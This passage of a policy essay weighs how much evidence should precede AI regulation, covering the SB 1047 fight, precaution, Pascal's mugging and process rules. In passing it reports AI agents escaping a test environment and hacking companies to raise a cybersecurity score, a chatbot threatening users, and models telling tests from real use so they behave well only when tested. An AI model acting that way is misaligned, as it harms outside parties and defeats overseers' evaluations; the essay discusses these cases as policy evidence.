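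Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom the following week. Then Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law "at this time". They preferred to prevent biological and nuclear attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. But they supported the bill's whistleblower protections and a new public reporting requirement, so they evidently wanted more evidence for some provisions than for others.

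In a coalition letter, NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, called the harms "entirely theoretical". Roll Call (2024) reported that opponents ranged from Google to Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve (Newsom, 2024). But he refused to accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". These positions are compatible, because evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous can arrive before a disaster does. Newsom did not say what evidence would be enough. He also objected that the bill did not cover smaller, specialized models that might prove just as dangerous, which is a reason to write a broader law, not to wait.

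In a statement, California State Senator Wiener replied that Governor Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He rejected any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis. A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53.

### From marginal risk to rules on use

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had campaigned against SB 1047. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that existing law already covers AI as it covers any other computer system. He said governments should depart from that law only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", and that discussion of those risks still consisted of research questions and hypotheticals.

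Casado took the idea of marginal risk from academics but gave it a stricter definition. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for whatever risk AI adds to that of existing technologies like search engines. Casado used it for a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms once did. If AI made an ordinary kind of cyberattack five times as common, that would be a large marginal risk under the paper's definition but might not count as one under Casado's.

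Since then, he and his firm have moved from asking for evidence to opposing rules on how companies develop AI. In *The State of American AI Policy* (August 2025), Casado, Midha and Torenberg welcomed the shift in Washington from pausing AI to winning a race, and complained that people had wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear danger. In a conversation published by a16z, Casado and his fellow speakers said governments should regulate how people use AI rather than its development. They argued that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, defended the same principle in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*.

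On this view, it is hard to see what evidence could justify a rule on building or releasing a model. Casado's 2024 argument had a high evidence threshold. The newer argument replaces that threshold with a claim about which rules work, and the claim is weakest for the most serious harms. A person planning a massacre is already willing to break the law. If an AI system causes harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended, there may be no misuse to punish.

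The argument over evidence has also become mixed up with an argument over who should regulate. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that states should defer to Congress on the subjects SB 1047 covered, and Lofgren repeated the point when she praised the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats. Newsom thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. In May 2025, the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Someone can favor federal rules without wanting to wait for more evidence, but if Congress blocks state laws without passing its own, the effect is the same as waiting.

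### Rules for harms nobody has seen

A rule written for a harm nobody has observed may target the wrong thing. Newsom feared that a law covering only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security". Bommasani and colleagues warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the risks it addresses.

Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In a passage quoted by Jotwell, an online review of legal scholarship, they wrote that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They expect that if superintelligence arrives, people will be better able to prepare for what follows. They say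 this conclusion depends on their rejection of "fast takeoff", in which AI's abilities would leap ahead too quickly for anyone to adapt.

Under the cost-loss version of the threshold rule, even near-certainty that AI is dangerous would not justify a measure so badly aimed that it prevents almost none of the loss. So the argument for waiting can succeed without showing that the danger is unlikely. It has less force against rules that don't require anyone to predict the harm, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

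Casado also pointed to earlier false alarms. People had called GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security. People had also warned that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example. Such mistakes are a good reason to trust the next warning less. But Casado was writing in December 2024, before the incidents and test results of 2026.

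A record without harm is also weaker evidence of safety when the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. If only a much more capable model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, then the absence of such attacks in 2024 was about equally probable whether or not the danger was real (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

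### Burdens on people who have done no harm

Restrictions have drawbacks as soon as they take effect, while the harm they are meant to prevent may never happen. Lofgren worried mainly about open models, which anyone can download and adapt. SB 1047 would have held the original developer liable for what others did with a model, and she expected developers to stop releasing models openly as a result. Small companies that cannot afford to train their own would then lose access. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their systems down, and she thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that someone else could switch off. Casado stressed the benefits at stake, such as cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors.

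In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that limits on what AI companies may release are unfair, because they burden a tool's makers and ordinary users to stop the few people who might misuse it. They cited the U.S. government's attempts to control encryption software. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications, so they restricted exports, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The courts and the executive branch later undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

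Hill had a similar concern when he spoke of the "injustice" a mistaken measure might do. But the threshold rule already accounts for the burden of a restriction being certain while its benefit is uncertain. That difference alone doesn't show that the burden is larger than the benefit.

These drawbacks are also predictions. Lofgren did not have evidence that SB 1047 would end open releases in California. She had a reasonable guess about incentives and one comparable case, Meta's decision to withhold some advanced models from Europe because of its rules. That is some support, but if informed guesses can establish a law's drawbacks, it is hard to exclude them when estimating the danger the law addresses. Economists have since measured some effects of technology regulation, which gives the argument about drawbacks a firmer basis than it had in 2024.

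### Probabilities without a basis

The threshold rule needs a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a usable one for human extinction by AI. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They begin with legitimacy, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a forecast must therefore be able to explain the forecast to the people it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways it could do so.

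One way to estimate the risk is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of cases for extinction by AI. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

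Another way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate the probability of one because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to cause one. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but those estimates don't show whether people would keep control of the resulting system.

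That leaves personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Among "superforecasters", people who are unusually good at predicting world events, the median was 0.38%.

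Narayanan and Kapoor show why track records can't tell us which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities. One reports them accurately, while the other never gives a probability below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the accurate forecaster score higher, and under another, about a trillion. But the first rule sets no limit on the penalty for underestimating, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can never recover. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to aim high. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more inclined to take up forecasting, and they describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber.

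They accept that sound probabilities would matter. A 10% risk of extinction within a few decades, they write, would obviously make the issue a top priority. But they fear that when billions of lives are at stake, even a made-up 1% seems to justify stopping AI development. They recommend policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible".

By May 2026 their focus had shifted from the quality of forecasts to how much justification a government needs to intervene. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it rests on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs stronger justification. They say precaution is sometimes warranted, but they prefer to invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for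 synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws in their own systems. They think restricting access to the best closed models could gain a few months at most, because open models follow so closely behind them.

In November 2026 they are less dismissive of rapid change than their opponents often suppose. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization whose work will include looking for early warnings that AI is automating AI research. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they reported that in their first tests expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers AI agents produced, and they still expect people and organizations to limit how fast society changes.

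### Acting without a probability

A government that declines to act on an unreliable probability still has a policy. That policy is the better one only if the probability of a real hazard is below the threshold, and officials who refuse to estimate the probability are behaving as if it were. They may be right, but the unreliability of the forecasts isn't evidence that they are. A reader made much the same point in a comment on the 2024 essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high.

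Officials may not need a precise probability. Suppose, only for illustration, that they treat the tournament's two medians, 0.38% and 3%, as rough bounds. If a miss would be more than about 262 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is below 0.38%, and acting is better throughout the range. If a miss would be less than about 32 times as bad, the threshold is above 3%, and acting is worse throughout. The disagreement between the two groups matters only for measures whose ratio falls between 32 and 262. A measure that imposes little burden and would make some difference could pass easily, while a worldwide halt to AI development might not.

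The bounds could be wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say they are. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero. The calculation also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about legitimacy, since a government may owe the people it restricts an explanation even when it favors the restriction. But the people exposed to a catastrophe also have a claim on the government, and its inability to calculate the risk is a poor explanation to offer them if the remedy would have imposed little burden.

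### "Highly committal policy"

The two sides disagree less about the principle itself than the campaign against SB 1047 suggested. Bommasani and colleagues, whose group included Narayanan, asked for "a high evidentiary standard" only if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". In the same paper they supported transparency requirements for advanced models, suggested a registry of capable ones and wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible. This is close to Hill's scale, which required very strong evidence only for measures like forcing people to give up cigarettes. Casado, too, thought that one precaution, export restrictions on computer chips, had probably done some good.

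The seventeen researchers also proposed a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. An article in Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, pointed out that this resembles the if-then commitments AI companies had begun to make, promises to take a stated measure once stated evidence appears. SB 1047 would have required companies to write and keep such commitments, while largely letting them decide the content. The article called for anyone who wanted evidence-based regulation to name the evidence that would trigger it, and suggested that those who refused might simply want no regulation.

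Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was therefore about how burdensome the bill would be. If it mostly required large companies to make plans they had already promised, it belonged near the middle of Hill's scale, with the factory oil. If it would have ended the open release of advanced models, it belonged at the top. Bommasani and colleagues never defined "highly committal", so people who accepted their sentence could still disagree about whether to support the bill.

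### The charge of delay

The AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell see calls for more evidence as a familiar tactic. They write that companies used it over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, funding favorable science and insisting that nobody knew enough to act. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess the speakers. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the year of Hill's address. Another comes from the physicist Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990, and the third from Lofgren and other members of Congress, who were writing about SB 1047.

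The strongest testimony against waiting for proof comes from S. J. Green, who was head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s. Green helped the company play down the urgency of the health risks of smoking, then broke with it. He later called the insistence on scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay", and wrote that guilty parties tend to resort to it before anything else. He thought decisions about whether to act should rest on what is reasonable in the circumstances, a standard Hill could have accepted.

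Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 paper did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and cofounders of several AI companies, such as World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the seventeen researchers added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations.

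The complaint was fair, because readers of a paper on how much evidence should come before regulation ought to know which coauthors hold positions at companies that would be regulated. All seventeen coauthors and three new ones published a longer version in July 2025. They listed outside positions in it, including those at World Labs and Databricks, but not the Meta vice president's post. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation.

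Casado told an audience in December 2024 that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and that he should be a voice in the conversation but not drive it, according to Fortune (2024). That bias does not make his claim about marginal risk any stronger or weaker. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as alike. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto drew lessons from the tobacco industry's history in its 2025 report, but said it was not equating AI companies with tobacco companies.

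The comparison is also imperfect because nobody in 2024 had research on AI and mass casualties comparable to the large body of research on smoking that the Surgeon General's committee had reviewed. Anyone who still demanded proof about smoking in 1965 was dismissing that research, but a person could ask for similar research on AI in good faith.

A closer parallel is that the companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. A government that waits for proof may therefore be waiting for information that developers have little reason to release. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do with their systems,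 but they object to using the same reason to postpone rules that would make developers disclose what they know.

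## The case for restricting AI until it is shown to be safe

Other people want the developers of the most dangerous AI systems to show that these are safe before building or releasing them. A government could then restrict a system without waiting for evidence of harm, because the developer would have to supply evidence of safety. Governments already treat new medicines this way. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, where the law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, had no evidence at first that the drug harmed unborn babies. She kept refusing approval because the company had not given her enough evidence of safety, and the country escaped most of the disaster that Hill's audience had in mind. Such rules also delay drugs that work, which is the harm that Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat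 tried to measure.

### Three forms of precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules, and people who argue about it often have different rules in mind. In 2002 the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers distinguished three of them.

The mildest form of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty is no excuse for delay. Governments adopted it in 1992 as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Governments may still postpone a measure for other reasons, such as its expense. The toxicologist Steven Gilbert sees the precautionary principle reflected in Hill's closing lines, written 27 years before the declaration. Hill's text does support this form, and his remark about postponing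 action is not limited to serious or irreversible threats.

A stronger form of the argument is that officials may restrict something because they can't tell whether it is dangerous. Hill supports this only in part. He would have restricted a morning-sickness drug on slight evidence of harm, because he thought the restriction would do little damage. That example still involves some evidence, and he told his audience not to ignore "the knowledge we already have". Nothing in his address supports acting on ignorance alone.

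The strongest form of this position requires officials to prohibit an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Hill's text doesn't support this requirement. He wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people change their fuel or give up cigarettes, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. But his examples were all things that people already used. He never considered whether a company should have to show that a product is safe before selling it, and banning a product that doesn't exist yet doesn't take away anything people already enjoy. Someone could accept Hill's whole scale and still favor requiring proof of safety for new products, but they would need arguments that Hill didn't give.

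### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the plainest demand for proof of safety in AI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI systems.

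The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as calling it a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. The signatories also argue that controllable AI tools built for specific problems in health or energy can provide most of the benefits without the danger. If they are right, restrictions that proved unnecessary would do fairly little harm. This claim about benefits is the part of their case most open to dispute, because nobody knows what superintelligence could do that narrower tools could not.

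The consensus condition sets a high evidence threshold for lifting a restriction. Hill refused to give every critic the power to delay action against a hazard, but requiring broad consensus gives critics much of that power over the developer.

Public buy-in is a matter of consent rather than evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts, and the signatories think developers owe one to the people they put at risk. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A campaigning organization commissioned the poll, but the result is at least a reason to doubt that the public has consented.

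### Limits that labs pass in stages

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a less absolute restriction. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

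Companies rarely ask to carry the burden of proof themselves. OpenAI already had some experience of this. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had asked in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. It was the first leading lab to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

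Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In a short commentary with the same title as their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is reasonable for the proposal, which doesn't yet include a limit, but unfair to the principle, since a lab that followed it would sometimes have to stop.

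Altman and Brockman did suggest a yardstick, called perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as writing that the figures would help competitors, but that the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this.

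Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. But he objected that loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of what makes models useful, and possibly dangerous, comes from a later stage called reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.

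Figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) support Kaplan. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. According to the summary of Anthropic's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), such a limit might also push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

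Computing power, as a measure, has a similar weakness. SB 1047 would at first have covered only new models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Faisal reports that Anthropic used fewer than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the labs to verify the results. He does not reject making labs stop until they can show adequate safeguards. But a rule meant for the most dangerous systems prevents little of the loss if its criteria miss them, and it can then fail the cost-loss test even when the danger is grave.

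### A mistake nobody could correct

Governments that fail to act against an ordinary hazard can usually act later. British governments were slow to act on smoking in the 1950s, and many people died as a result, but later governments could still ban advertisements and raise taxes. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. If people permanently lost control of AI, they might understand the mistake but be unable to correct it. By contrast, a government that imposed a needless prohibition on AI could later lift it.

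This difference lowers the threshold probability in two ways. It makes a miss worse, because the loss includes everything that people would have done afterward, and it makes a false alarm less bad, because the benefits of AI are only delayed. Irreversibility is therefore probably the best argument for restricting AI before anyone has proved the danger.

However, a delay is also irreversible for someone who dies waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to find. A government that can lift a prohibition may still fail to do so, especially if researchers can't study the prohibited systems.

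### When the loss has no limit

Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, so some people think the loss has no clear upper bound. The threshold rule then gives strange results. The threshold probability is about 0.1% if a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, and about one in a million if it is a million times as bad. As the loss grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and almost any suspicion appears to justify almost any restriction.

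Philosophers know a version of this problem as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day and use magic powers to repay him many times over. Pascal is almost sure this is a lie, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it. Someone who decides only by multiplying the probability by the reward has to hand over the wallet, and has to do the same for anyone else with a similar story.

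Like the mugger, a campaigner against AI could make up for weak evidence by describing a larger loss. People can describe a loss of any size, so no amount of reassuring evidence would be enough.

### The risks of restricting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including the precautions they are supposed to require, because restrictions also create risks. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal.

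Restrictions on AI carry such risks too. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. The signatories of the 2025 statement fear that superintelligence would take away people's freedom and civil liberties, but a surveillance regime could do that as well. If only careful developers obeyed a ban, careless ones would be left in the lead. Governments might also go to war over enforcing a ban.

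The cost-loss version of the rule can include these dangers. As before, C is the cost of the restriction, L the loss from a catastrophe and e the share of the danger that the restriction prevents. Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody acts, and let q be the probability that the restriction itself brings about an equally great catastrophe. If both probabilities are small enough to add together, officials who restrict AI face an expected cost of C + p(1 − e)L + qL. If they do nothing, they face pL. Restricting is better when

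p > q/e + C/(eL)

As L grows, the last term approaches zero, but q/e stays the same. An enormous loss therefore makes ordinary costs irrelevant, but officials still have to ask whether the restriction makes a catastrophe less likely overall.

Suppose a prohibition would prevent half the danger and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. The probability of an AI catastrophe must then exceed 2% to justify the prohibition, however much anyone values the future. Someone who puts that probability at 10% could favor the prohibition, while someone who puts it at 0.5% should oppose it.

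The formula also helps explain what is wrong with paying the mugger. At odds of a trillion to one, Pascal has no more reason to believe that paying will bring him the reward than that it will lose him an equally great one. Both probabilities are guesses, and either could be larger.

### Ruling out the mugger

A common reply is to count a catastrophe only if someone can describe a credible way for it to happen and has some evidence for the steps. The mugger's magic fails this test. An AI catastrophe does better, since researchers can describe how a system might pursue aims nobody intended and avoid correction, and they have seen parts of this happen. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, but that is still far from taking permanent control of the world.

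Hill did not always require a mechanism. He was sure there was a hazard at the nickel refinery even though nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he had the deaths of 27 men from two kinds of cancer as evidence. When a hazard has not yet killed anyone, a credible mechanism has to supply much of the evidence that deaths would otherwise provide.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested treating a chance below one in 10,000 as zero, since that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of fifty-six would die within the day, and such men don't worry about it. But small risks add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-20,000 chance of disaster 10,000 times has accepted a total risk of about 39%. If every lab judged each training run separately by a cut-off like Buffon's, the labs could approve every run and still create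 a large total risk.

Officials could instead put a bound on the loss, for example by counting only people alive today. Extinction would then mean about eight billion deaths. If a needless prohibition caused 80 million deaths by delaying medical research (an invented figure), the threshold probability would be about 1%. That is low, but evidence could plausibly put the danger above or below it. However, this reply gives future generations no weight, which many people find hard to accept.

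Sunstein's own solution was a narrower rule for catastrophes, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". Under it, officials who can't assign a probability to a catastrophic worst outcome should guard against that outcome, while considering the expense of the precaution and the new risks it creates. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody can give a usable probability of extinction by AI, because the rule doesn't require one. Officials still need some way to tell a real possibility from a fantasy, so the rule depends on the test of a credible mechanism.

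In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel keeps the precautionary principle but requires precautions to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the standard of evidence that justifies it doesn't also justify rejecting it. If a merely conceivable AI takeover is enough to justify a prohibition, then a merely conceivable war over enforcing the prohibition is enough to rule it out. Officials have to raise the standard until it supports only one side. Efficiency means choosing the less burdensome of two precautions that are both consistent. Limits that labs pass in stages would then be preferable to a complete prohibition if they gave the same protection. Kaplan's figures suggest that limits based on perplexity alone would not give the same protection.

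### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Many supporters of restriction would say that Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to their argument, because they don't think the probability of catastrophe is tiny. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, reports that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. It cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

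Estimates vary widely. In an earlier survey, from 2022, about half of the researchers gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and a quarter gave zero, according to Fortune (2023). In that year's forecasting tournament, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. All three sets of numbers are also three or four years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

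If the probability of extinction from AI is 10%, a prohibition that worked perfectly would be worthwhile as long as failing to restrict dangerous AI were more than nine times as bad as restricting safe AI. Few people would put extinction below that. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would have to be a few hundred times as bad, but both harms would still be finite. The case for restriction resembles Pascal's wager, which relies on an infinite stake, only for people who put the probability at or very near zero.

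A high probability doesn't settle the other terms in the formula. If a prohibition would prevent only a tenth of a 10% danger, it is justified only if the loss would be more than a hundred times the burden of prohibiting, before counting the risks of enforcement. Critics who accept the 10% can therefore still oppose a prohibition if they think it would fail or do harm. Supporters have to show that it would work, however large the potential loss.

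### What proof of safety would take

Phillips and Goodman object that demanding proof of safety "merely reverses the default" of demanding proof of harm. Their objection is consistent with the threshold rule, which favors neither side at the start.

But the rule assumes the evidence already exists, and someone has to produce it. Developers know the most about their systems and have little reason to look for evidence of harm if its absence counts in their favor. Putting the burden of proof on them gives them a reason to test. Companies have sometimes accepted this burden. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies still released these models without proof that they were safe.

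Proof of safety also needn't mean certainty. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new system is catastrophically dangerous, and that allowing a dangerous system would be 999 times as bad as restricting a safe one. Restriction is then justified if the probability of danger is above 0.1%, so the developer has to reduce the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:999. That takes evidence 111 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is dangerous.

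Current tests may fall far short of this. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous system might behave well only during tests. If a safe system always passes a test and a dangerous one passes half the time, a pass only halves the odds of danger, lowering the probability from 10% to about 5%. Repeating the test won't help if the system recognizes it every time. For a system this dangerous, requiring proof of safety would in practice prohibit it until researchers invent better tests.

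The same result could be nearly good enough for a less harmful system. If a miss were only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 4.8%, and a pass would leave the probability of danger just above it, at 5.3%. Passing one more test that didn't share the first one's weakness would probably bring the probability below the threshold. Developers can therefore be required to provide more evidence of safety for systems that might do more harm, much as Hill wanted more evidence of harm for more burdensome restrictions.

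## The case for starting with cheap rules that produce evidence

People who want to wait for evidence of harm and people who want proof of safety argue mainly about rules that would limit what developers may build or release. Others think governments can start now with rules that cost much less and would help show whether stricter ones are necessary. This position fits Hill's scale, in which each action has its own evidence threshold, but adds a kind of action he didn't discuss. The measures in "The Case for Action" all remove a suspected cause, such as a drug or an oil, and none would help show whether the suspicion was right. Yet in Hill's best example, he could tell that the nickel refinery had become safer after 1923 only because somebody had recorded when each man started work there.

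### Substantive and process regulation

Casper and colleagues, who see a familiar delaying tactic in calls for more evidence, also propose what governments should do while the evidence is thin. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how developers work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They argue that a poor understanding of the risks can justify postponing substantive regulation, but that "the exact opposite applies to process regulation", because process rules can improve that understanding.

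This claim is stronger than the claim that process rules need little evidence because they are cheap. A developer's report is most useful when regulators know little, because that is when it is most likely to change what they do. If they already knew that a system was dangerous, another report would add almost nothing.

Waiting may not produce the evidence, because companies have reasons not to write it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 decision against the carmaker, as a case in which internal messages about risk hurt the company. A company that avoids recording dangers leaves little for a later investigation to find. If every developer has to keep the same records, none gains an advantage by leaving dangers out.

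Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for regulators, none of which requires anyone to know in advance which dangers are real. Some would help a government learn what exists: a public institute that studies AI, a register of advanced models, basic facts about each model's scale and intended behavior, and records of the computing power developers use. Others would require someone to look for danger, through the developer's own risk assessments, independent assessments, monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents. Developers would also have to document their precautions, including risk-reduction plans, security measures, and any shutdown procedures. The remaining four would help other people use the information: public access to redacted documents, power for courts to compare one developer's documents with another's, labels on AI-generated content, and protection for whistleblowers.

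The item on shutdown procedures shows how light these rules can be. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, while Casper and colleagues would only require them to document whether they have a procedure for doing so. That documentation would not protect anyone by itself.

In their comparison of seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 objectives. The United States had adopted one, a government institute.

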